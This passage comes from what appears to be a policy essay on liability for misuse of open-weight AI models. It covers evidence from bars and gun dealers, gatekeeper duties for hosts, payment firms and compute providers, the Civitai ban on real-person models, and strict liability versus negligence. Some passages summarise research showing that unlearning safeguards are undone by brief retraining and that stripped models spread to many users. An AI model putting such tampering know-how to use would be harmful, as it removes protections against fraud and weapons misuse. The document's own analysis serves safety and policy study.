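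Some of those bars may have been careful, for much the same reason that harmless buyers leave in Hay and Spier's example. Andrew Reina, who founded a small insurer for bars, says in Claims Journal's *Can Captive's Hands-On Vetting of Bars Provide Answer to SC Liquor Liability* (2026) that most insurers look only at alcohol sales. Such an insurer can't tell a careful bar from a careless one with the same sales, so it has to charge both the same.

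Reina's company inspects bars unannounced. On one visit, Reina heard a customer order ten jelly shots at a dollar each and decided not to insure the place. Another bar's best quote from conventional insurers was $42,000 a year, and the company offered it cover for $23,000. The company has signed up only 39 establishments so far, and one insurance agent doubts that such close scrutiny can last.

The state has since reduced bars' liability. Under the law that took effect in January 2026, juries divide the fault among everyone responsible, including people the victim didn't sue. *H 3430 Section by Section* (2025), a summary of the bill by the contractors' group Carolinas AGC, also describes a 50% cap on the share of damages a bar owes in a drunk-driving case. Either change helps a bar that played a minor part, but may again leave the victim undercompensated if the driver has no money.

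The evidence from bars applies best to businesses that deal with the misuser directly. A bartender can check a customer's age, count the drinks and refuse the next order. The operator of a nudify website or a hosted model can do something similar because it receives the photograph or the request. The developer of an open-weight model can't, so a 6% fall in alcohol-related road deaths is poor evidence of how much misuse developer liability would prevent.

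### Gun dealers and gun makers

A gun maker is more like an open-weight developer, because it loses control of the gun at the sale and usually never meets the person who fires it. It can still change the design, for example by adding the locks Hay and Spier mention, which stop a child from firing a gun by accident. A maker could also decline to produce armour-piercing bullets. But American courts have traditionally refused to hold a manufacturer liable when its product worked as designed or when the user meant to injure someone.

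Gun dealers do meet their customers, and some sell to "straw" buyers, people with clean records who buy guns for those who can't legally own them. In the late 1990s, Chicago police sent undercover officers into suburban gun shops to make purchases that the dealers should have refused. The city then sued dealers, distributors and manufacturers. Detroit and Gary, Indiana, also combined stings with lawsuits.

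*Effects of Undercover Police Stings of Gun Dealers on the Supply of New Guns to Criminals* (Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues, 2006) compared these three cities with others that had no such campaign, using counts of recently sold guns that police recovered from criminals. The flow of new guns to criminals fell abruptly by 46% in Chicago. It declined gradually in Detroit and did not change significantly in Gary.

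The stings, lawsuits and publicity happened at the same time, so the study can't show how much of the Chicago decline was due to liability. Damages can't explain the decline, because the Illinois Supreme Court threw out the city's suit in 2004. Dealers may have feared legal costs, prosecution or the loss of a licence. The study also measured new guns rather than shootings, and criminals could still get older guns. A dealer can respond to a sting by turning away suspicious customers, which an open-weight developer can't do.

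When Hay and Spier wrote, Congress was considering bills to block lawsuits against the gun industry over "the misuse of their products by others". It passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in 2005. The act bars most civil suits against makers and dealers for crimes that other people commit with their guns. It still allows some suits, including those against a dealer who supplies a gun to someone likely to misuse it and those against a company whose knowing violation of a law on gun sales led to the harm.

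Mexico tried to use the second of these exceptions in 2021, when it sued several American gun makers and a distributor for allegedly helping dealers sell guns illegally to traffickers who supplied drug cartels. Mexico said the makers knew that some dealers were doing this, kept supplying them and failed to tighten controls. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit, holding that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers aided and abetted illegal sales. Knowing that some dealers break the law and failing to stop them was not enough without more active help.

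The immunity act covers guns and ammunition, not software. The Court's reasoning about aiding and abetting is broader and suggests that a developer wouldn't become an accomplice to fraud merely by knowing that some people who download its model are fraudsters. Residual liability wouldn't require proof that the developer was an accomplice, but a legislature would probably have to create it, and Congress chose to limit liability for guns instead.

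The gun industry is a poor test of residual liability for manufacturers. Courts rarely made gun makers pay before 2005, and the act has blocked most suits since. No one knows whether paying damages regularly would have led them to fit more guns with locks or stop supplying careless dealers.

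## Who could block misuse, and what happens when the law makes them try?

The law could also place duties on gatekeepers, the third parties that can withhold something a misuser needs, as a bartender or gun dealer can turn away a suspicious customer. A gatekeeper duty aims to penalise only the failure to block misuse, unlike residual liability, which makes a developer pay even for harm it could not have stopped. For open-weight models, the main potential gatekeepers are the developer before release, the sites that host the weights, the companies that rent out computing power, and payment firms.

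### Four conditions

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise gatekeepers, people who could prevent a wrong but neither commit it nor chiefly profit from it. Accountants whose clients commit fraud are a typical case. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four conditions for imposing such penalties. Ordinary penalties must be unable to deter serious misconduct. Potential gatekeepers must not already have enough reason to block it. They must be able to stop it reliably, even if the wrongdoer would rather go elsewhere. The law must be able to get them to detect it at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent people who deal with the same gatekeeper.

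Fraud and fake nudes made with open models easily meet the condition about penalties, since police charge so few online offenders. Whether they meet the other conditions depends on the gatekeeper. The main difficulty is that a wrongdoer turned away by one gatekeeper may be able to use another. Suppose a nudify site needs a web host, a payment processor and an advertising network, and each independently turns away half of such sites. Only one site in eight gets all three. But if any of 20 web hosts will do, and each independently refuses 90% of such sites, a site that tries them all still has about an 88% chance of finding one. In that case, a duty on a single host achieves almost nothing. *Multiple Gatekeepers* criticises earlier research on securities fraud for assuming a single gatekeeper, when several usually work on the same deal and depend on one another.

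Kraakman divided gatekeepers into whistleblowers, who report wrongdoing they come across; bouncers, who refuse people on simple grounds; and chaperones, who know their clients well enough to watch and influence them. A site where strangers download files can be a bouncer at best, because it doesn't know its users the way a chaperone such as an accountant can.

Such duties are common outside AI. Van Loo (2020), in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, finds that American law already requires large companies to police other firms in areas such as environmental protection, employment and consumer protection. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists familiar weaknesses of this approach: gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongs, and they earn their income from the clients they are supposed to watch.

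### The argument over internet providers

A similar debate arose over internet service providers in the early 2000s. In *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, Lichtman and Posner (2004) argued that providers should bear some liability for viruses and other malicious code that their subscribers create or spread. The people who write viruses are usually untraceable, and they cannot pay for damage that reaches billions of dollars. A provider has a known address and controls each subscriber's connection to the public network.

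Lichtman and Posner would consider making a third party liable only if it is well placed to detect or deter the wrong, or if its business unavoidably causes harm that it should take into account when deciding how much business to do. Neither condition is enough by itself to justify liability. For example, a telephone company could reduce crank calls by monitoring everyone's calling patterns, but they would not make it liable because the monitoring would invade customers' privacy and block many legitimate calls.

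*Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs* (Hamdani 2002) accepts that providers should face some liability but warns against making them pay for all the harm their users do. A provider that bears all of the legal risk but gets little of the value will block too much. In April 2000, for example, the rock group Metallica sued Yale University because students were using its network to swap music through Napster, and Yale promptly blocked Napster. The students lost whatever lawful use they made of it, a benefit Yale had never shared.

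The same thing can happen on a site that hosts models. Suppose the site must decide whether to keep two add-ons for an image generator, each with an expected harm of $200. It should keep the first, which is worth $500 in total to the site and its users, and remove the second, which is worth $100.

| What the site earns | Share of the harm it pays | Add-on worth $500 | Add-on worth $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
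| $5 per add-on | 100% | Removes it | Removes it |
| $5 per add-on | 2% | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| 10% of the add-on's value | 10% | Keeps it | Removes it |

Reducing the site's liability leads to the right decisions only in the last row, where the site's income rises with the value of what it hosts. Hamdani therefore recommends strict liability with reduced penalties for businesses like auction sites, which take a percentage of each sale. A site that offers free model downloads earns no such percentage, so no single reduction in liability will make it sort good add-ons from bad ones.

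Hamdani suggests two other approaches. Lawmakers could regulate the contract between provider and user so that the two can bargain more easily over what the provider removes. Or a court or regulator could decide how much monitoring is worthwhile. A host that did the required checks would then owe nothing for misuse the checks missed, and it would have no reason to delete every doubtful file. This second approach is difficult because the court or regulator has to know which checks are worth their cost.

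Lichtman and Posner would keep internet providers liable and use a tax break or subsidy to keep marginal subscribers online. They attribute the risk of over-blocking to the fact that a subscriber also benefits other people, such as friends and online shops. Restaurants similarly bring customers to neighbouring businesses, but cities still enforce the health code. Lichtman and Posner are less concerned that providers don't capture the full value of their service, since sellers in competitive markets rarely do, and nobody concludes that those sellers should take less care.

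That answer suits a company that charges for access, and can add the cost to its price, better than a site that gives models away. A general subsidy might keep a free hosting site open, but it would give the site no reason to keep any particular model that might lead to a lawsuit. Even for companies that can charge more, Hamdani (2003) points out in *Gatekeeper Liability* that higher prices may drive away only the law-abiding clients, much as they drive away harmless buyers in Hay and Spier's example.

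Dourado's *Internet Security without Law* objects to liability for a different reason, which is that internet providers had already developed informal ways of making one another deal with malicious software. This challenges the condition that private incentives be too weak. Internet providers are poorly placed to block misuse of open models anyway. A virus has to cross the network, but a face-swapping program can run offline, and encryption usually hides the contents of a scammer's messages.

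Lichtman and Posner also advise courts to distrust companies that deliberately arrange not to be in control, which is more awkward for developers. Their example is a taxi company that makes each cab a separate corporation to limit what victims can collect. A developer that publishes weights also gives up control by choice. However, the taxi company's arrangement does little for passengers, whereas a hospital that runs a model on its own machines gains something from the developer's lack of control. The suspicion seems more justified when a developer skips a precaution that would have burdened those users little, such as testing the model before release.

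### What the developer can do before release

Zittrain predicted in 2006 that as online services became less centralised, governments would ask software developers to make programs they could recall or alter after a user had installed them. Nobody has a reliable way to do that with published weights, so the developer is a gatekeeper only until release.

A developer can begin by testing how dangerous a hostile user could make the model. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Wallace and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, the altered model was at most slightly more capable than other open models.

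Such a test can prevent misuse only if the developer is willing to change its plans in response to the results. Comparing a new model with existing open models is also a weak standard when many developers use it. If each release can be 10% more dangerous than the last, five releases could raise the danger by 61%. The test also measures only what attackers can do with today's methods, but the weights will still be available when better methods are developed.

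Removing dangerous material from the training data has been the most durable safeguard in tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) trained models from scratch without documents related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, for example through a search tool.

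Casper and colleagues report that the filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, though it also removed many harmless documents. They cite a finding by Wallace's team that one version of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, and note that developers often don't publish enough detail for anyone to work out why results differ. It is also unclear how to filter out hacking without removing knowledge that defenders need. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, add a commercial obstacle: coding skill is useful for attacks, but customers will also pay for it.

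Defences that developers add after the main training have held up much worse. "Unlearning" methods try to remove a dangerous ability from a trained model and make the removal hard to reverse. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples undid these methods. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che and colleagues (2025) undid leading methods with at most 16 steps of retraining. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps, which is far more, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the experiments used different models and tests.

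Casper and colleagues think that resistance to tampering can at best make harmful retraining burdensome. Even a large burden may not matter much because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a single modification can put an unsafe model in the hands of many users. If stripping out a model's safeguards takes $2,000 of skilled work and 1,000 misusers download the stripped version, the cost is $2 per misuser. A defence that made the work ten times as expensive would raise that to $20, which wouldn't discourage someone planning a $50,000 fraud. To be useful, the defence has to stop the most capable person willing to publish a stripped model.

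A developer can also release a model gradually, first offering it through an API, watching for unexpected uses, and publishing the weights only if nothing alarming happens. The developer can then learn about misuse while it can still ban accounts and change its plans. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes making the degree of openness depend on how well a developer has shown that the model is safe.

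Giving the weights only to approved users is risky, because one of them can pass the file on. Meta tried this in February 2023 with its first LLaMA model, which it offered to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Approved users can instead work with the model on the developer's servers, which avoids such leaks but gives up some of the privacy and freedom that make open weights useful.

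The last option is not to publish at all. This keeps the developer's own model out of circulation unless someone steals it. But Özcan and colleagues observe that another company can freely publish a model that the first considered too dangerous. In the earlier example, where most of the fraudsters would switch to a rival's model, withholding the model would prevent $20 million of harm a year. If another developer released an equally capable model after six months, the total benefit would be $10 million. A six-month delay could be far more valuable if the danger is a biological weapon and governments use the time to prepare.

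### Hosting sites and the pressure on Civitai

A hosting site's operators can see the files that people upload, their descriptions, the sample images and the number of downloads, but not what anyone does with a file after downloading it. Misuse is therefore easy to detect when a file's purpose is obvious, as with an add-on that bears an actress's name and reproduces her face, but hard to detect when the file is a general-purpose language model, which is useful to fraudsters and translators alike.

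*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to produce images of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image-generating models. Users had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Making one took as few as 20 pictures of the person and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

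Civitai's rules already prohibited sexual images of real people, but the site could enforce them only on its own platform. Someone could download an innocent-looking model of a celebrity's face and combine it with a pornographic model on their own computer.

Civitai tightened its rules on extreme sexual content in April 2025, partly because of pressure from payment companies. Its card processor stopped serving it in May anyway, and later that month Civitai banned all models made to depict real people. 404 Media described the ban as a serious setback for people who make sexual images of others without consent.

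The pressure worked quickly because Civitai needed card payments and couldn't easily replace the processor. No court had to identify anyone who had made a fake nude. But the processor saw only Civitai's account and its general line of business, so it couldn't distinguish harmful models from harmless ones. The ban that followed covered material used to make fake nudes, but also political satire and models that people had made of their own faces.

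Users responded by re-uploading the banned models to Hugging Face, often under names that didn't reveal whom they depicted. By July 2025, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them there, about a seventh of the number that Hawkins and colleagues had counted, although the two counts don't cover exactly the same files. The ban probably made it harder for a casual user to find a model of a particular person, but no one has measured whether it reduced the number of fake nudes.

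Civitai's users had no say in the processor's decision. *The New Gatekeepers* warns that badly designed enforcement duties can give private companies unaccountable power. A legal duty could at least specify what a payment firm must look for and let a customer challenge the decision. A site can't count on either when a processor acts on its own policy.

Payment firms are better placed to act against sites that sell nudified pictures than against sites that share models. In 2025 the publication Indicator studied 85 nudify websites and estimated that together they might earn up to $36 million a year. Such sites need to take money from thousands of strangers. They usually need other suppliers too. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or related services to 62 of the sites, and 54 let customers log in with a Google account. Some of these suppliers are large, easy to find and able to see what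 the sites advertise on their front pages.

### What a computing provider can see

Companies that rent out computers know who pays, how many chips each customer uses and for how long. They usually don't inspect what customers run, and many customers choose them because they promise not to look. A provider could verify identities and refuse people with a record of abuse, or it could report crimes it learns about.

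This could matter for the largest open models. Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining them takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk of misuse comes mostly from well-resourced groups. Such a group might have to rent machines, but it might instead own them, rent them in another country, or rent them through a company that looks legitimate. Computing providers hardly meet Kraakman's conditions for smaller models, which a misuser can run on a laptop.

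Even when misusers rent machines, the provider may have trouble telling them from honest customers. Suppose 10,000 customers run large open models on one company's machines, and ten of them are fraudsters who will each cause $200,000 of harm. The company's software flags nine of the ten, but also flags 1% of the honest customers, or about 100. Each customer brings the company $1,000 in profit, and each honest customer would lose $20,000 if cut off.

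Liability for the fraud gives the company a strong reason to cut off fraudsters but almost no reason to avoid cutting off honest customers. If it is liable, it will cut off all 109 flagged customers, giving up $109,000 in profit to avoid $1.8 million in damages. The honest customers will lose $2 million. The company could identify them by spending $1,000 on a closer review of each flagged customer, but it won't, because the reviews would cost $109,000 and save only $100,000 in profit.

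### Evidence of over-blocking

Banks have behaved much like this hypothetical company. Governments require them to watch for money laundering and can impose large penalties on those that fail. In December 2012, HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion to settle American charges. The following year, Barclays decided to close the accounts of many money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, which Somalis abroad used to send money to their families. Dahabshiil won a temporary court order to keep its account but eventually had to leave. Barclays had not accused it of laundering money, but the small profit from a customer in a risky business did not justify the potential penalty.

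Charities have had similar trouble. *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (Eckert, Guinane and Hall, 2017) found that two-thirds of surveyed American charities working abroad reported problems with their banks. Delayed transfers were the most common problem, and about 6% of the charities had had an account closed. These figures are self-reported, and some of the problems would have occurred without money-laundering rules. Still, the survey suggests that exclusion from banking is only part of the harm, since far more charities kept their accounts but faced delays, fees and requests for paperwork.

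American websites avoid liability for their users' copyright infringement if, among other things, they promptly remove material when a rightsholder complains. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample drawn from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them to Google's search engine. About 30% of the sampled requests were of questionable validity, and about 4% targeted material that plainly wasn't the work allegedly infringed. A site that receives millions of complaints can't examine each one carefully, and *Who Do You Sue?* explains that removing lawful but controversial material reduces its legal risk and expense.

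A site may also drop a whole service. In 2018 Congress made websites partly liable if they knowingly facilitate sex trafficking. *You Can't Say That on the Internet* (2021) says the change came at the expense of other content. Within days of the vote, the classified ads site Craigslist closed its US personals section, including ordinary dating ads.

These cases show that over-blocking happens, but not that the duties did more harm than good. Sag (2017), in *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law*, says there is no easy way to compare the lawful expression that the copyright rules make possible with the expression that wrongful complaints suppress, or to weigh either against the harm from infringement. Spier (2025) argues that the economics doesn't justify shielding online platforms from liability across the board, and supports more liability in many settings. Hamdani's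 analysis suggests being most careful with services that earn little from each user and can't cheaply tell good uses from bad. The risk of harmful over-blocking is near its highest for free hosting of general-purpose models and near its lowest for a payment account for a website that openly advertises undressing strangers, because a mistake there would hurt very few lawful customers.

### Which gatekeeper for which harm

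Kraakman's conditions point to different gatekeepers for different kinds of misuse, and the developer is the best choice less often than one might expect.

| Misuse | Best-placed gatekeeper | Why | Who gets past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nudes sold by a website | Payment firms, web hosts, app stores | The site has to advertise and take money | People who run the model at home |
| Models of a particular person's face | Hosting sites | The file's purpose is often obvious | People who rename the file or share it privately |
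| Romance fraud | Banks, gift-card sellers, messaging services | They handle the payments or the accounts | Scammers whose victims insist on paying |
| Hacking with the largest models | Computing providers, to a limited extent | Some attackers must rent machines | Groups with their own or foreign machines |
| Help with biological weapons | The developer, before release | Filtering can remove specialised knowledge | People who use another model or supply the knowledge themselves |

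The most useful gatekeepers against romance fraud are businesses outside the AI industry, such as shops that sell gift cards. When a worried-looking customer buys thousands of dollars' worth, the shop can ask who the cards are for. These businesses already have some reason to act, and a legal duty to do so would delay honest customers, but they can intervene without tracing the scammer's AI model or preventing anyone from copying it.

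With biological weapons, by contrast, an attacker may need no payment processor, hosting account or rented computer that would reveal the plan, so there might be no one who could refuse them service after the model is released. The material a developer would filter out is also specialised enough that most users would never miss it. The developer's duty therefore matters most for biological weapons, even though it can't cover models that are already public or those that other developers release.

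After a model is released, gatekeepers can stop only people who still need their services. A payment firm can intervene at any time against someone who sells fake nudes, because the seller has to keep taking payments from customers. But someone who makes them in private needs to download the model only once. By the time Civitai banned models of real people, users had downloaded them millions of times, and the ban left those copies on their computers.

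## Should a developer pay for all misuse or only when it was careless?

Legal scholars disagree about whether developers of the most advanced AI should face strict liability or pay only when they were careless. Gabriel Weil, who proposed punitive damages for near misses, wants strict liability, while Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends a negligence standard.

### The case for strict liability

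Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. American law makes blasters pay for injuries from flying rubble and tiger owners pay for bites, even if they took reasonable precautions. Both activities are uncommon and remain dangerous even when done carefully.

American lawyers often define carelessness with Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a person is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden is smaller than the expected harm it would prevent. In *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, Weil objects that people who pass this test have too little reason to do less of a risky activity or choose a safer form of it. An SUV is more likely than a small car to kill a pedestrian it hits, but courts rarely ask whether a careful driver should have bought the small car.

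The liability rule can also affect whether a developer hosts a model or publishes its weights. Suppose misusers would cause $20 million of harm with the hosted model and $100 million with the published one, and publishing would earn the developer an extra $10 million. If courts regard both kinds of release as reasonable after proper testing, a developer liable only for negligence would test the model and publish it. Under strict liability, it would owe another $80 million if it published, so it would host the model instead. Hosting is the better result unless publishing is worth more than $70 million to other people.

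Ramakrishnan replies in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that courts can treat the release itself as careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan and Weil both cite *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 English case about a woman who sued after a cricket ball hit her outside her home, and lost. Lord Reid, one of the judges, ruled against her because he thought the risk was extremely small, but he said that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground at all if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan takes this as evidence that negligence can cover the decision to do something dangerous. Weil thinks Lord Reid came close to strict liability, because he refused to consider how hard the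 risk would be to reduce.

A court might well find it careless to publish a model that gives working instructions for a biological weapon. A court is much less likely to call it careless to publish a face-swapping model with thousands of honest users, so Weil's objection is stronger for ordinary fraud than for catastrophes.

Strict liability also gives developers a reason to take precautions that courts can't see. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell 2018) describes a hunter who notices hikers in the morning, shoots at a distant deer in the afternoon and hits one of the hikers. A court is unlikely to learn that the hunter had seen them, so the hunter may escape liability under negligence. A developer's staff may likewise have had doubts about a test result but never written them down. Weil adds that negligence only requires developers to follow established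 safety practices, whereas a strictly liable developer gains from finding better ones. This matters for open-weight models because few safeguards survive retraining.

### Benefits the developer can't charge for

Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the theft, a result he thinks virtually no court would accept. The developer would also have to pay for similar thefts by other users, although it receives only a small part of what honest users gain.

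Suppose a developer would earn $50 million by releasing an open-weight model, other people would gain $500 million, and misuse would cause $100 million of expected harm. The release would be worth $450 million on balance. But a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $50 million, so it would withhold the model.

The next table compares this model with one that would earn the developer as much and cause the same harm, but benefit other people by only $20 million. Releasing the second model would leave society $30 million worse off. The table assumes that the developer takes reasonable care and that victims can trace all the harm.

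| Rule | Model worth $500 million to others | Model worth $20 million to others |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Developer loses $50 million and withholds it | Developer loses $50 million and withholds it |
| Negligence, if courts don't question the release | Developer gains $50 million and releases it | Developer gains $50 million and releases it |
| Strict liability with a subsidy equal to others' gain | Developer gains $450 million and releases it | Developer loses $30 million and withholds it |

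Negligence would also lead to the right decision on both models if courts weighed the whole benefit of each release against the harm. The developer would then owe nothing for releasing the more valuable model and $100 million for releasing the other. Ramakrishnan regards this flexibility as the main advantage of negligence, and *The Domain of Torts* argues that American courts already weigh costs and benefits this way when an activity's benefits are public. The court would have to estimate what strangers gain from free copies, but only precisely enough to tell whether the total benefit exceeds the harm.

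If harm were hard to trace, a strictly liable developer would again be more willing to release a model. It would withhold the more valuable model only if victims could trace more than half of the harm.

Ramakrishnan also objects that insurers would struggle to price the risk of a general-purpose model. The developer of a model that only reads X-rays can list most of the ways it could hurt someone, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), California's highest court gave a similar reason for not making a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by other companies' products used with its own, doubting that manufacturers could insure against "unknowable risks and hazards". But under negligence, those losses still occur and fall on victims, who are even less able than developers to foresee how a stranger might misuse a model.

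There is some evidence that liability can drive useful products off the market. Ramakrishnan cites American vaccines, where research revived and companies brought out several new products after Congress shielded manufacturers from lawsuits. Congress also set up a programme to compensate people injured by vaccines.

### Can subsidies solve the problem?

Shavell accepts that strict liability alone discourages activities that benefit outsiders, but thinks the remedy is to add a subsidy. Suppose each blasting job causes $5,000 of harm and brings the community $1,000 of benefits. The blasting firm should pay the difference, $4,000, but strict liability adds $5,000 to its costs and negligence adds nothing. Combining strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy brings the firm's payment to $4,000. Under negligence, the firm does the right amount of blasting only if the outside benefit equals the harm.

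Weil agrees, and notes that Congress already spends billions of dollars on AI subsidies. He thinks letting developers impose some of their risks on others is a badly aimed subsidy, because it rewards dangerous projects as well as useful ones. This subsidy would make sense only if strict liability reduced the benefits to outsiders by more than it reduced the harm, and the government had no better way to reward those benefits.

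Ramakrishnan doubts that any agency could measure the benefits of a technology with so many unpredictable uses. A general subsidy also wouldn't correct the developer's decisions about what a model can do. Suppose that before releasing a model, a developer must decide whether to remove its ability to find security flaws in software. The ability is worth $40 million to companies that would use it to repair their own software and $1 million to the developer, but criminals would use it to cause $10 million of harm. A strictly liable developer would remove it, giving up $1 million to avoid $10 million in damages. A $500 million subsidy for releasing the model wouldn't change that decision if the developer received the money whether or not it kept the ability. The government would have to offer more than $9 million for keeping that ability, and then make a similar calculation for every other ability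 that criminals might use.

Shavell's solution of pairing strict liability with a subsidy is right in principle, but a court can't create the subsidy. Ramakrishnan thinks that a detailed scheme is unlikely to arrive soon, and that until then judges should avoid strict liability for activities with large public benefits.

Legislators or courts could instead limit strict liability to unusually dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen. The programming tutor would then be safe from lawsuits over stolen cryptocurrency. Ramakrishnan replies that the line is hard to draw because danger is a matter of degree. A model that can attack a power grid unaided is more dangerous than one that finds flaws in complicated code, which is more dangerous than one that finds flaws in simple code. A court would have to decide how much risk is too much, as it already does in negligence cases. He also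 expects that, as powerful models spread, publishing one that can help attackers will often be worthwhile because it helps defenders more.

This compromise faces a further difficulty in American courts, which generally impose strict liability only on uncommon activities. If many developers released models with the same dangerous ability, a court might decide that such releases had become common and apply negligence instead. Shavell found no other country with this restriction and argues that it is a mistake. A common activity does more damage in total than an equally dangerous rare one, so he would sooner exempt the few people who keep poisonous snakes from strict liability than the millions who drive.

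### When a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer

Strict liability has another weakness if a catastrophe would cost more than the developer owns. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything whether or not it was careful, but under negligence a careful developer would keep its assets. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence therefore gives developers a stronger reason to be careful. He adds that a company's lawyers can use this point in internal arguments about safety spending, which they couldn't do under strict liability.

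In one example, a developer has $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose one of three safety regimes or do nothing. The harm and the total are averages weighted by the probability of the catastrophe.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $4 billion |
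| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive regime is clearly best for society. Ramakrishnan says that negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced or comprehensive regime, depending on which it expects a court to require. His figures support this only for the advanced regime.

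To see why, assume that the developer cares only about its expected cost and knows in advance which regime the court will treat as reasonable care. Assume also that the court would certainly hold it liable whenever the law makes it liable, and that safety spending doesn't reduce the $5 billion that victims could collect. The next table shows the developer's expected cost in millions of dollars, including safety spending.

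| Rule | None | Basic | Advanced | Comprehensive | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 100 | 60 | 75 | 205 | Basic |
| Negligence, court requires advanced | 100 | 60 | 50 | 200 | Advanced |
| Negligence, court requires comprehensive | 100 | 60 | 75 | 200 | Basic |
| Negligence with causation excuse, court requires advanced | 75 | 35 | 50 | 200 | Basic |
| Negligence with causation excuse, court requires comprehensive | 95 | 55 | 70 | 200 | Basic |

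Under strict liability, moving from the basic regime to the advanced one would cost the developer $40 million and save it only $25 million in expected damages. Under negligence, if the court requires the advanced regime, the same move would free the developer from all liability and save it $50 million. But if the court requires the comprehensive regime, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected cost of $60 million, so it would rather be careless and risk bankruptcy.

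A court can therefore get more safety by setting a lower standard of care. Ganuza and Gomez (2003), in *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability*, prove this for injurers who can't pay in full. They recommend requiring the ideal level of care or the highest level the injurer can be induced to take, whichever is lower. In Ramakrishnan's example, the developer would meet a standard that cost up to $60 million. Requiring the advanced regime instead of the comprehensive one would cut the expected harm from $2 billion to $1 billion. But the court would have to know the developer's worth and defend a standard it knew was too low.

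The last two rows of the table include a defence that the simple version of negligence leaves out. A careless defendant can escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even with proper care. The chance of a catastrophe is 1% with the basic regime and 0.5% with the advanced one. If the court required the advanced regime and the developer used only the basic one, it would expect to pay $25 million in damages, for just the 0.5% that its carelessness added. Together with the $10 million it spent on safety, that comes to $35 million, less than the $50 million it would cost to comply.

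The developer chooses the basic regime under negligence with the excuse, just as it does under strict liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that this holds generally when care makes accidents rarer and doesn't use up collectable assets. If care uses up those assets, an injurer that takes too little care under strict liability takes even less under negligence with the excuse. It pays damages less often, so it gains less from having spent money that victims would otherwise collect.

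Even without the excuse, negligence does better than strict liability only for developers of certain sizes. If the court requires the advanced regime, a developer complies when its assets exceed $4 billion, while under strict liability it chooses at least that regime only when they exceed $8 billion. For the comprehensive regime, the thresholds are $30 billion and $37.5 billion. A developer worth $50 billion would choose the comprehensive regime under either rule, although it couldn't pay for most of a $200 billion catastrophe.

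The advantage also disappears if detection is unlikely. A developer with $5 billion in assets meets the advanced standard only if its chance of being held liable for carelessness exceeds 80%. Under strict liability, it doesn't pay for even the basic regime if its chance of being held liable is below 20%. Investigators would presumably work much harder to trace a $200 billion catastrophe than a romance fraud, but an attacker who ran the model privately might leave little evidence.

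Uncertainty about what a court would call careless can also discourage a developer from taking more care. Suppose the developer knows that a court would call the basic regime careless but isn't sure about the advanced one. It chooses the advanced regime only if it thinks the chance that a court would call that regime careless is below 40%. For a new technology with few settled safety practices, a developer could easily think the chance is higher.

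### What victims would have to prove

Under negligence, a victim must show that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. If the developer skipped a test, the victim must show that the test would have prevented the harm, perhaps by leading the developer to find the danger and withhold the model. Weil thinks this will often be impossible because AI models are opaque, and counts this difficulty as another reason for strict liability. Under either rule, the victim must also link the harm to that developer's model.

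Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the requirement when the defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. When a company fails to warn customers of a danger, courts often presume that the customers would have heeded a warning.

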